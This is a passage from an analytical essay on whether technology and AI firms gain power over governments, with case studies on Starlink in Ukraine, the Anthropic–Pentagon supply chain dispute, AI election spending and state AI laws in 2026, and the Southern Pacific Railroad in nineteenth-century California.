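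The claim that a supplier's leverage helps it win more outsourced work has the least support. SpaceX's revenue from the Defense Department grew from about $200 million in 2022 to a projected $3 billion in 2025, while Musk's political influence also grew. But SpaceX had cut launch costs to about an eleventh of the Shuttle's, so it might have won the work anyway. Better evidence would be a case where an agency chose a supplier's worse offer because it feared losing that supplier's other services.

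Späth and Molinero Junior also cite a 2025 law that gave technology companies rules they wanted on stablecoins, which are digital currencies tied to the dollar. They say the companies got these rules through allies in office and campaign money. Neither method requires the state to depend on a company's products.

Outsourcing can grow while the supplier's leverage shrinks. The Pentagon has ordered a military satellite network, Starshield, from SpaceX, but will own and control the satellites.

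### Starlink in Ukraine

The Pentagon had reason to want that control. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Ukrainian forces came to rely on Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, to communicate and operate drones. That September, Ukraine tried to send explosive sea drones against the Russian fleet at Sevastopol, in occupied Crimea. Starlink didn't work near Sevastopol, and Musk refused an urgent request to extend coverage there because he feared Russia would escalate.

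Späth and Molinero Junior write that Musk turned Starlink off for certain operations. His biographer, Walter Isaacson, first said that Musk had done this at Sevastopol, then corrected himself and said that Musk had declined to turn it on there. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered a shutdown in parts of southern Ukraine in late September 2022, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. According to Reuters, Ukrainian units lost their connections and an attempt to encircle Russian troops failed. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

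Even on the account more favorable to Musk, a foreign businessman decided whether an army could carry out an attack. Ukraine badly needed the service and had no good substitute, so by Emerson's measure Musk had great power over it. He used that power to block particular operations, and there is no sign that he wanted to run the Ukrainian government. Ukraine was also a foreign client and could not legally compel an American company to do anything. A host state can, and in 2026 the United States used its legal powers against one of its leading AI companies.

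### Anthropic and the Department of War

American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The terms for military users had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the department told Anthropic in fall 2025 to permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible.

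On February 24, 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If it refused, he threatened to designate it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for companies tied to foreign adversaries, or instead to use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. He was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to national security while also treating it as essential.

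Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave the Department of War and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He made the designation formal on March 3. The following morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

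The department had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the government's measures on March 26, and on August 27 she ruled most of them unlawful. She found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for criticizing it in public and had not given the company a hearing first. The statute in her case concerns sabotage by an "adversary", and she held that Anthropic wasn't one. She stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier.

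The Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the other designation, citing the active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On September 25 it upheld the designation two to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that this second statute covers manipulation by "any person", so the government didn't have to show hostile intent. The majority also disagreed with Lin about the motive, concluding that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term and that the company's public advocacy played no part.

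The two courts also assessed the technical risk differently. The government had first claimed that Anthropic could interfere with Claude during military operations. Lin found it undisputed that the company can't alter or shut down a model after delivering it, or see the department's prompts. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the government dropped the claim. But the appeals court thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could supply altered versions. At the May hearing Judge Neomi Rao, who voted with the majority, called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. The government had conceded in California, however, that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box model. If building restrictions into a model is enough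 to justify excluding its developer, the department could exclude almost any AI developer it stopped trusting.

The September ruling lets the department remove Claude and keep contractors from using it in their work for the department. It doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government (ETV Bharat, *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

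### Which side needed the other?

The department needed Claude enough to keep using it for months after calling it a threat. It relied on Anthropic's models in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to CNBC reporting cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). In April, while the designation was in force under one of the statutes, officials were discussing how to use Mythos, a new Anthropic model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities. The National Security Agency was already deploying it, according to news reports cited in Lin's order.

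But the department had alternatives. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors, none of which had raised such concerns, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break. Several civilian agencies cut off Claude within days. Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported that as of September 11 the department expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic by October. In the terms of the benefits agency example, the department judged accepting the two limits a greater burden than seven months of switching.

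Anthropic could have survived losing the $200 million agreement. The greater danger was losing other customers, because the government, unlike an ordinary customer, could tell thousands of other companies to cancel their contracts too. More than a hundred businesses contacted Anthropic with worries about the government's measures, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic feared losing at least half of its revenue from defense contractors and similar clients, and billions of dollars in 2026 revenue overall.

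Hegseth saw the dispute as a company's attempt to set military policy and accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operations. Thayer (2026) makes a more careful case in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but objects to a supplier of mission-critical AI reserving control over lawful military uses. The worry is reasonable because, if the department had been unable to replace Claude, Anthropic's terms would have determined whether it could use AI for some purposes that Congress had not forbidden.

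Michael also said that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them for permission if it needed an exception in an emergency. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic wanted any other role in operational decisions. The company was refusing to sell its product for two purposes, but the department could buy from other suppliers. Anthropic repeatedly offered to help it switch, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to rule through dependence.

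The dispute could instead be read as showing that the state can punish a leading AI company. The state was certainly able to exclude one from military work and frighten its customers. But the courts have so far blocked the wider ban, and Anthropic went public on November 19 in an offering that raised $81.3 billion, the most in history according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Investors evidently didn't expect the dispute to ruin the company.

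The case supports the second reading better than the first, but only for a company with close competitors. If Claude had been a year ahead of every other model, Hegseth would have had much more trouble giving it up. The dispute is also weak evidence about quiet influence, because a firm that wanted to steer the department would probably have accepted "all lawful uses", kept its place on the classified networks, and let officials grow more dependent on it.

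### Public dependence

A firm might also gain power because voters need its product. By July 2025, about 700 million people used ChatGPT each week, roughly a tenth of the world's adults, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), a study by OpenAI staff and outside economists. More than 70% of messages were unrelated to work. The largest category was practical guidance, such as tutoring and how-to advice, and about 6% concerned health, fitness, beauty or self-care. In January 2026, OpenAI said that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health. In an early 2025 Pew Research Center survey, 28% of employed American adults had used ChatGPT for work.

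These figures measure use, but even daily users of a service may be able to replace it quickly. Italy provided a small test in 2023, when its data protection authority had ChatGPT blocked for about four weeks. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. People also turned to tools to get around the block. Users probably rely on AI for more tasks now, but they also have more good models to choose from.

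Firms have tried to rally their users against government decisions, with mixed results. In 2015, New York's mayor, Bill de Blasio, proposed limiting the number of Uber cars. Uber added a mock "de Blasio" option to its app that showed passengers very long waits, and the city dropped the plan, but it imposed a limit in 2018. In March 2024, TikTok urged its users to call Congress about a bill to force its sale or ban it. Calls flooded congressional offices, but a House committee approved the bill 50–0 that same day. The bill became law in April, although Trump later repeatedly postponed enforcing it.

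Popular products therefore give firms a way to mobilize people, but it is unreliable and works only on certain issues. Users have an obvious reason to oppose a ban on their chatbot, but less reason to call a legislator about merger law or safety inspections, where a firm might most want control. Users may also be attached to the product rather than the company. When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o model from ChatGPT in August 2025, many users protested against OpenAI, which soon restored the model for paying customers.

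### Firms need the state too

AI firms need permits, electricity and export licenses, which governments control, as well as land, chips, contracts and legal protection. In *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox*, Singh and Reuel (2025) argue that states and AI firms can each strengthen or weaken the other, so one side's gain need not be the other's loss. A state can subsidize a firm or break it up, and a firm can supply a state with surveillance tools or threaten to relocate. Singh and Reuel cite a forecast that data centers' electricity demand will more than double by 2030, to around 945 terawatt-hours a year. A government could restrict AI firms' access to the grid, limit their supply of chips, or require independent safety tests before they release a model.

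Some of these threats would also hurt a government that carried them out. Cutting a data center off from the grid would shut down any hospital and ministry software running there. Musk faced the same problem with his spacecraft, since grounding it would have hurt SpaceX as well as NASA. Safety tests and procurement rules are more credible threats because a government can impose them without shutting down services it uses.

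Emerson's theory also shows why mutual dependence doesn't make power disappear. Two partners who can't run their farm without each other are as evenly matched as two acquaintances who hardly need each other, but the partners can demand much more of each other. A state and a firm that badly need each other might likewise each concede what the other cares about most. The government could get military systems and surveillance tools, and the firm could get lenient merger and safety rules.

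In that case neither side would be ruling the other, but competitors and citizens could lose as much as under capture. An outsider who saw only that the firm kept getting the rules it wanted could easily mistake the bargain for capture. To tell them apart, the outsider would need to know what the officials were getting in return and whether they could still end the deal.

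## Keeping questions off the political agenda

A firm that bargains with officials has to give them something in return. It would have to give up less if nobody ever proposed the tax or safety rule it wanted to avoid. A record of the disputes it won and lost would then look ordinary, because it would leave out the most important issue, which was never raised.

Political scientists distinguish three ways of exercising power, often called its three faces. Suppose an AI firm wants to avoid a tax on data centers. It could defeat a bill that would impose the tax, make sure no legislator introduces one, or lead the public to think such taxes are foolish.

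In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl examined open disputes over redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven, Connecticut, and recorded whose proposals succeeded and who blocked the proposals of others. By his test, a group has power if it gets its way when others openly want something else. He found that different people prevailed on different issues.

Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz replied in *Two Faces of Power* (1962) that Dahl had started his analysis too late in the political process. People can drop a grievance before it becomes a proposal because they fear reprisals, have no way to get a hearing or expect to lose, which is called a non-decision. To test for one, a researcher has to find people with a real grievance and learn what stops them from raising it.

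Steven Lukes went further in *Power: A Radical View* (1974), arguing that the most effective use of power is to prevent people from having grievances at all, by shaping what they want or think possible. Identifying this kind of power requires judging whether people would want something different without it, which is hard to do without assuming what is good for them.

### Two steel cities and a coal valley

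Matthew Crenson's *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971) compared Gary and East Chicago, neighboring steel cities in Indiana with very dirty air. East Chicago passed a law against air pollution in 1949, but Gary didn't pass one until 1962. US Steel had founded Gary and was by far its largest employer, while East Chicago had several big companies.

Crenson found little sign that US Steel had lobbied against an air pollution law. Gary's officials expected the company to object, so they held back. The company's executives agreed with campaigners that pollution was terrible but promised nothing. Using interviews with leaders in 51 American cities, Crenson also found that air pollution was less likely to become an issue where industry had a reputation for power.

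John Gaventa's *Power and Powerlessness* (1980) asked why people in a poor Appalachian coal valley so rarely protested. A British-owned company held most of the land, so a family that caused trouble could lose its home as well as its income. Gaventa argued that after repeated defeats, people stopped believing anything could change. But when the company's hold weakened or outsiders offered support, some residents did organize, which suggests that their earlier silence wasn't a sign of contentment.

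Nelson Polsby and Raymond Wolfinger, who had both studied under Dahl, objected that nobody can observe a non-event. A city council fails to discuss countless issues every day. A researcher who picks one and blames a company for the silence may only be recording his own opinion of what the council should discuss.

Matched comparisons answer part of this objection. East Chicago, also a steel city, passed a pollution law in 1949, so Gary's delay needs an explanation. But Gary, unlike East Chicago, relied on a single employer, and its residents may have decided that clean air wasn't worth the risk to their jobs. US Steel would still have had power over them, but through their dependence on the company rather than any barrier in the city's politics.

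### The fight over state AI laws

The largest open dispute over AI regulation in the United States is about whether a national law should override state laws, which is called federal preemption. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). By November, Republican lawmakers were trying again to preempt state laws (Quinlan, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*, 2025). In December, President Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and withheld some federal broadband money from states with "onerous" AI laws.

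Companies have also fought AI laws in individual states, with mixed results. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked Connecticut's governor to veto a broad AI law in May 2026, and he signed it anyway. But Colorado's legislature replaced the state's 2024 AI law before any court had ruled on lawsuits by xAI and the Justice Department. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The lawsuits probably weren't the only reason for the change, since Colorado's governor had expressed doubts about the original law when he signed it.

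The leading bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. After Democrats won both houses in November 2026, Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, outlined a version that would let stricter state laws stand. Her Republican co-sponsor hadn't agreed to the changes, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the president, who prefers light regulation, could also veto any bill.

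By Dahl's test, the companies that wanted preemption had lost as of early December 2026, because they had asked for it openly for more than a year and hadn't gotten it. But Congress hadn't passed a broad AI safety law either, so companies still faced few AI-specific rules in states without their own AI laws.

### Money in the 2026 elections

Two networks of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on elections, took opposite sides on AI regulation. The totals come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, and the New York figures from Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics*.

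| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Backers include | Investor Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |
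| New York's 12th district | More than $8 million against Alex Bores | More than $13 million for him |

Leading the Future's record looks better than it is because the group gave much of its support to candidates in safe seats. Most of the candidates it backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Leading the Future's best-known victory came in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Alex Bores, who had sponsored the state's AI transparency law, lost to Micah Lasher with about 35% of the vote to Lasher's 39%. It is unclear whether the group's money decided the race. Lasher was the favorite from the start, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg put at least $10 million behind him. Bores's odds on a prediction market rose from 10% when the group entered the race to 31% the day before the vote, so its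 attacks may have helped him by making him famous.

The result also did not give the industry a friendly congressman. AI-related groups spent more than $27 million on the race, yet both leading candidates had proposals that much of the industry would hate. Bores had proposed taxing AI use and equity in frontier AI firms. Lasher supported a national moratorium on building data centers, and in his victory speech he promised not to take his cues from either of the two big AI companies involved.

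Ordinary lobbying costs far less. OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

Election spending can also influence politicians who never become targets, much as US Steel's reputation influenced Gary's officials. The crypto industry's super PAC spent more than $40 million against the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown in 2024, and he lost. Transformer describes Leading the Future's campaign against Bores as a similar warning to other candidates. But The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that Brown ran again in 2026 and won, although the crypto industry spent $64 million to stop him. The AI networks also became more cautious. They largely stopped spending after the primaries, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending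 had gone to contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis summarized in *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026).

The warning didn't silence everyone, since members of Congress had introduced at least 99 AI bills by October. A researcher could test whether it silenced some by comparing legislators in safe seats with vulnerable legislators who hold the same views. If only the vulnerable ones stopped proposing AI rules after Leading the Future launched in August 2025, fear would be a good explanation.

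### Voluntary promises in place of law

A company can also head off a law by promising to do voluntarily what the law would require. On September 29, 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the companies as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and says the accord is not legally enforceable.

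The accord hasn't produced a non-decision so far, because it hasn't persuaded enough people to drop the subject. In an exit poll five weeks later, 56% of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan kept working on her bill.

Voluntary schemes and private deals could still narrow the debate. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that rules for a few frontier AI companies would leave out market concentration and corporate surveillance in the businesses AI depends on, such as cloud computing and search. They also criticize the government's reliance on informal negotiation. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models,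 then lifted the restriction within weeks, after private talks. The public has little chance to raise questions that officials settle in private.

In California, a group that complained of being excluded from discussions about AI rules got a law it wanted within months. In February 2026, the head of the state's labor federation accused Governor Gavin Newsom of leaving unions out of those discussions, according to the L.A. Times' *Unions square off against AI — and Newsom — in push for regulations* (2026). In September, Newsom signed a bill the federation had sponsored, which stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or fire workers. A business group had led the opposition to the bill, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*.

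### Experts and evidence

Four studies have examined how companies influence AI policy. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the interviews, more often than advocacy (13), influence over academics (10) or control of information (9). The interviews record what experts believed rather than what companies achieved, and they took place before the fights over preemption and the midterms.

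*Why and how is the power of Big Tech increasing in the policy process?* (Khanal et al., 2025) applies to generative AI the theory that governments act when a problem that people recognize, a workable proposal and a favorable political moment come together. Khanal and colleagues argue that large technology companies influence all three, partly because they control the technology that policymakers are trying to understand. The article doesn't measure how often this influence succeeds.

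*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), by Birhane and colleagues, lists 27 mechanisms of capture and draws on 100 news articles. News coverage can show that companies use a particular method, but it is much less useful for finding non-decisions, because reporters rarely write about bills that nobody thought to introduce.

The fourth study is *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* by Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026). When an American agency plans a rule, it usually has to publish a proposal and invite comments. The researchers collected 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. After discarding very short comments and mass mailings, they used an AI model to extract citations from the remaining 2,664 comments and tested its accuracy against comments they had labeled by hand.

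If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should have contained the most evidence. They contained less than those of every other group except individuals:

| Commenter | Citations in a comment of equal length (business = 1) |
|---|---|
| University | 2.4 |
| Civil society organization | 2.3 |
| Government body | 2.2 |
| Trade association or coalition | 1.7 |
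| Business | 1 |
| Individual | 0.6 |

Universities cited research articles about eight times as often as businesses did. Businesses weren't unusually likely to cite their own work. Thirty-eight commenters accounted for 55% of self-citations, and only ten of them were businesses.

These results count against one theory of how companies capture regulators, but not against capture in general. The study didn't measure whether citations changed any rule. A company that built the model under discussion might cite little because officials already treat it as the authority. Companies can also leave citing sources to their trade associations, which cited many more legal and government sources than the companies did. An agency receives comments only after it has asked a question, so the study can't detect the questions that agencies never asked.

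Funding could affect those earlier choices. Tran and colleagues cite research arguing that AI companies, like tobacco and fossil fuel companies before them, pay for academic work, and that they also control the data and computing power researchers need. A professor who relies on a company's computers might avoid a topic the company dislikes without being asked. Researchers could test for this effect by comparing the topics chosen by funded and unfunded academics who had similar interests before the funding began.

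The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, tracks former Biden officials who now work in AI. In *What the AI Industry Gains from Hiring Former Biden Officials*, Dardari (2026) argues that such hires help the industry get lax rules and lucrative contracts. But companies also hire former officials for their knowledge of the subject. The argument would be stronger with evidence that officials softened their positions in the months before they left for an AI company.

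### Is the race with China a manufactured belief?

AI firms would benefit if officials and voters believed that nobody can stop AI progress, because regulation would then look pointless. They would also benefit from the belief that the United States must beat China, which makes regulation look dangerous. AI firms and their allies promote this second belief. After the New York primary, for instance, Leading the Future listed winning the race against China among its aims.

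But officials had their own reasons to believe in a race. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. China also has capable AI developers, so an official could conclude from the news alone that there was a race.

The belief in a race with China also hurts some companies. Lau and colleagues report that Nvidia's chief executive spent months lobbying for permission to sell the company's H200 chips to China. The administration agreed in December 2025, but by November 2026 members of both parties wanted tighter controls. If the industry manufactured the race, it created a serious problem for its leading chipmaker. Companies that build AI models have more to gain, since chip controls hold back their Chinese competitors.

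The belief that AI is inevitable seems weaker among voters. Two-thirds said in an NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good, and voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers. People who thought the buildout was unstoppable would have had little reason to vote for limits on it.

Officials may be more fatalistic. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) reviews a book by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, who complains that debates about AI often treat its development as too speculative or too inevitable for today's decisions to matter. Officials might absorb this view from AI executives they admire, much as some critics say regulators absorbed bankers' views before 2008. Or they might reach it on their own after watching AI improve for several years.

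Comparing officials who have similar politics but different amounts of contact with AI companies could help separate these explanations. If those with little contact were as convinced as those with a lot, personal contact probably wasn't the cause, though both groups could have heard the companies' message through the media. The persuasion experiments described earlier show that AI can shift opinions in one conversation, but they don't show where existing beliefs came from.

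### California's auditing laws

Laws that AI companies support are especially hard to interpret. On September 9, 2026, Newsom signed two laws on AI auditing, SB 813 and AB 1405. OpenAI supported both, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

From 2029, only auditors registered with the state may check whether AI systems have the controls that California law requires. An auditor can't have a financial interest that would impair its objectivity, and can't evaluate its own earlier work. But the laws don't require any company to get an audit. A company that chooses to get one may reduce its legal liability, as Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains.

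Critics could see this as a weak substitute for oversight. An L.A. Times column, *Of course the government should regulate AI* (2026), argues that AI companies welcome regulation only when they have designed it. California's recent history gives this some support. Newsom vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024 after technology companies objected, although he said he was concerned that it ignored whether systems were used in high-risk settings. SB 1047 had a section on outside audits. Its successor, SB 53, became law in 2025 without one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). OpenAI then backed auditing laws that left the audits optional.

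Free-market critics have the opposite worry, that large companies support rules their smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Reason's *The Age of Stupid—and Self-Serving—AI Regulation Is Here!* (2026) cites Mark Zuckerberg's 2018 statement to Congress that a company as large as Facebook could comply with new rules more easily than a startup. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argues that big companies don't need to capture the regulations because the companies originated them. This criticism doesn't fit California's two laws well, since a startup doesn't have to buy an audit. It would fit better if courts or customers came to expect one.

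Supporters say the laws stop companies from being the only judges of their own systems. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said the state couldn't expect the industry to "grade its own homework", as CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports. A state also needs competent auditors before it can require audits. Nine days after signing the laws, Newsom issued an order that moved some of their deadlines up by about a year and raised the possibility of placing auditors inside frontier AI companies. The order suggests that optional audits did not satisfy the state, even if OpenAI hoped they would.

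OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements, which counts against the idea that it supports only voluntary ones. But a company can support national rules partly to escape stricter state rules, so OpenAI's response to a proposal for compulsory audits in California would be better evidence of its motives.

Anthropic faced that suspicion in September, when the press obtained a draft federal bill the company had shared with congressional offices. The draft would have overridden some state AI laws. Anthropic's head of federal affairs replied that the company wanted common standards for matters such as incident reporting and would revise the draft to make clearer that states keep an important role. He also said that since 2024 Anthropic had wanted Congress to override state AI safety laws only if it passed a very strong federal standard. The blogger thezvi responded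 in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* that the draft was not a very strong standard.

Given these disagreements, it is risky to say that "the industry" keeps an issue off the agenda. OpenAI's president paid for a network that wanted light regulation while OpenAI itself was asking for mandatory rules, and Anthropic's money helped the network's opponents. One firm may sponsor a proposal that another wants to keep off the agenda. A proposal that would hurt every AI firm should have more trouble finding a sponsor, but even that isn't certain, since Public First's network spent more than $13 million on a candidate who wanted to tax frontier AI firms.

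## The Southern Pacific Railroad in California politics

AI firms in 2026 often want different laws and pay for opposing campaigns. Late nineteenth-century California, by contrast, had one dominant company, the Southern Pacific Railroad, and few people in the state could match its money or organization. The railroad worked through parties, elections and public offices without replacing them, so its history is a good test of whether a firm can capture a government that still answers to voters.

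The Southern Pacific grew out of the Central Pacific, the western half of the first transcontinental railroad, which Leland Stanford, Collis Huntington, Charles Crocker and their partners completed in 1869 with large public subsidies. In *The People versus the Octopus*, the historian Gendzel describes the company's near-total control over transport into, out of and within California. It was also the state's biggest employer and biggest private landowner. When the price of a crop rose, the railroad charged more to carry it and kept most of the gain. Towns had to pay for a connection. In 1872, Crocker told the Los Angeles City Council that if it refused, "I will make the grass grow in the streets of your city."

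### Passes, retainers and conventions

The Southern Pacific gave free passes to legislators, congressmen and judges. It hired the best lawyers in the state at generous salaries, and sometimes hired members of Congress while they were considering railroad bills. According to Gendzel, it also paid newspaper editors for favorable coverage. It gave other people jobs or lower freight rates. Legislators whose districts still lacked a railroad were reluctant to offend the company that might build one.

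Between 1875 and 1885, the Central Pacific's general and legal expenses averaged more than $500,000 a year, and its leaders often approved payments without asking where the money went. Some of it probably bought votes, though less than many Californians believed. Large-scale bribery is hard to hide, and a company with so many other favors to offer didn't need much of it. A legal retainer is also harder to condemn than a bribe, because railroads need lawyers.

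Party conventions gave the company a cheaper way to influence elections. Delegates chose the nominees for state office, so a company that controlled most of a few hundred delegates could decide who ran in November without persuading any voters. If it did this in both parties, people could vote freely and still elect someone who would leave the company alone. As early as 1873, Eugene Casserly, a U.S. senator from California, complained that the railroad acted as a third party inside the other two.

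William F. Herrin, the Southern Pacific's chief counsel from 1893, later ran its political work. The Anaheim Gazette's *What's Doing in Politics* (1908) called him "chief of the railroads' political bureau". He relied on local bosses, such as Abe Ruef in San Francisco. At the 1906 Republican convention, Ruef gave his delegates' votes to James Gillett, the railroad's choice for governor, who won the nomination and the election. Ruef later said that Herrin had paid him $14,000.

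### A regulator that couldn't read the books

In 1879, after several years of hard times and growing anger at the railroad, Californians adopted a new constitution. It created a commission of three elected members who could set railroad rates, inspect the companies' books and tell them how to keep their accounts. An earlier board had failed because the railroads refused to send the reports it requested. The new commissioners had so much formal authority that the Central Pacific's land agent compared them to the Czar of Russia.

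The first three railroad commissioners took office in 1880. J. S. Cone was a rich rancher and a friend of Stanford's. George Stoneman, a future governor, had a reputation for defending the public. C. J. Beerstecher was a San Francisco lawyer who earned about $50 a month and came from the workingmen's movement, so Stoneman expected him to be an ally.

Cone and Stoneman spent five or six days a month on the job. The commission mostly approved the rates that the railroads already charged and the accounts they already kept. Stoneman once tried to examine the books, but he said he couldn't understand them, and he had no authority to hire an expert.

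In February 1881, the commissioners adopted lower passenger fares and a new freight schedule. Cone took both to the railroad's general manager for comment, and the company objected. Apparently without asking the other commissioners, Cone agreed to hold back the fare cuts if the company accepted the freight schedule. The commission did nothing more about passenger fares until August 1882.

Cone bought a ranch in April 1881 and sold it that September to the Southern Pacific's treasurer, at a profit of about $100,000. In these years he also bought 34,000 acres from the railroad for about $29,000, after its land agent had refused to sell part of the tract to a settler who lived there. A legislative committee later concluded that Cone had sacrificed the state's interests out of friendship for Stanford. It thought only a bribe could explain Beerstecher's behavior, although nobody produced direct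 proof of one.

The commission might have failed even with honest members, since part-time officials without accountants couldn't have checked a large railroad's costs. But the company needed only two of the three commissioners to outvote Stoneman every time, however honest he was.

The company eventually lost its majority on the commission. J. M. Bassett, a former secretary to Stanford who became a bitter critic of the company, claimed in 1895 that it had owned at least two commissioners on every board until the most recent election. By November 1896 the company was suing the board in federal court, in *Southern Pac. Co. v. Board of Railroad Com'rs of California*, which suggests it no longer controlled the commissioners. Even so, the commission never became much of a threat. Tulloch (1911), in *The Victory for Recall in California*, called it "very inoffensive" after thirty years.

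### What Huntington wrote in private

The best evidence of the company's intentions is the letters Huntington sent between 1875 and 1878 to David Colton, an associate in San Francisco. They became public at a trial in 1883, and the New York Sun printed them that December, according to a library's note on *How congressmen are bribed*, a pamphlet of extracts from the letters.

Huntington tried to choose congressmen. In 1875 he wanted to get rid of William Piper, a hostile Democrat from San Francisco. He suggested that if Piper won his party's nomination, the company should run a second Democrat to split the vote and elect a Republican. Piper lost his seat in 1876, though the letters don't prove that the company was responsible. In 1877 Huntington reported that the Senate's railroad committee was just what he wanted. He also hid his connections to allies. When one man was going south to campaign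 against subsidies for a rival railroad, Huntington told him to send word through someone in New Jersey instead of writing to him directly.

Several letters seem to be about bribes. In one, Huntington wrote of Washington that "the boys are very hungry and it will cost considerably to be saved." He later denied meaning anything improper and said he had told his agents not to buy votes.

But the letters also show Huntington's frequent frustration. He complained that Washington was killing him, and he called the Congress of 1878 the worst body of men ever assembled. That year Congress passed a law he had fought, which made the company set aside money to repay its federal debt. So the letters are strong evidence that Huntington was willing to pay for influence, but not that he usually got it. They mostly concern Congress and end before the railroad commission existed.

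### Historians shrink the Octopus

Californians called the Southern Pacific the Octopus, a name that Frank Norris used for his 1901 novel about it. In 1996, a Los Angeles Times column still claimed that the railroad had owned governors, entire legislatures and political parties. Three historians have challenged this picture in different ways.

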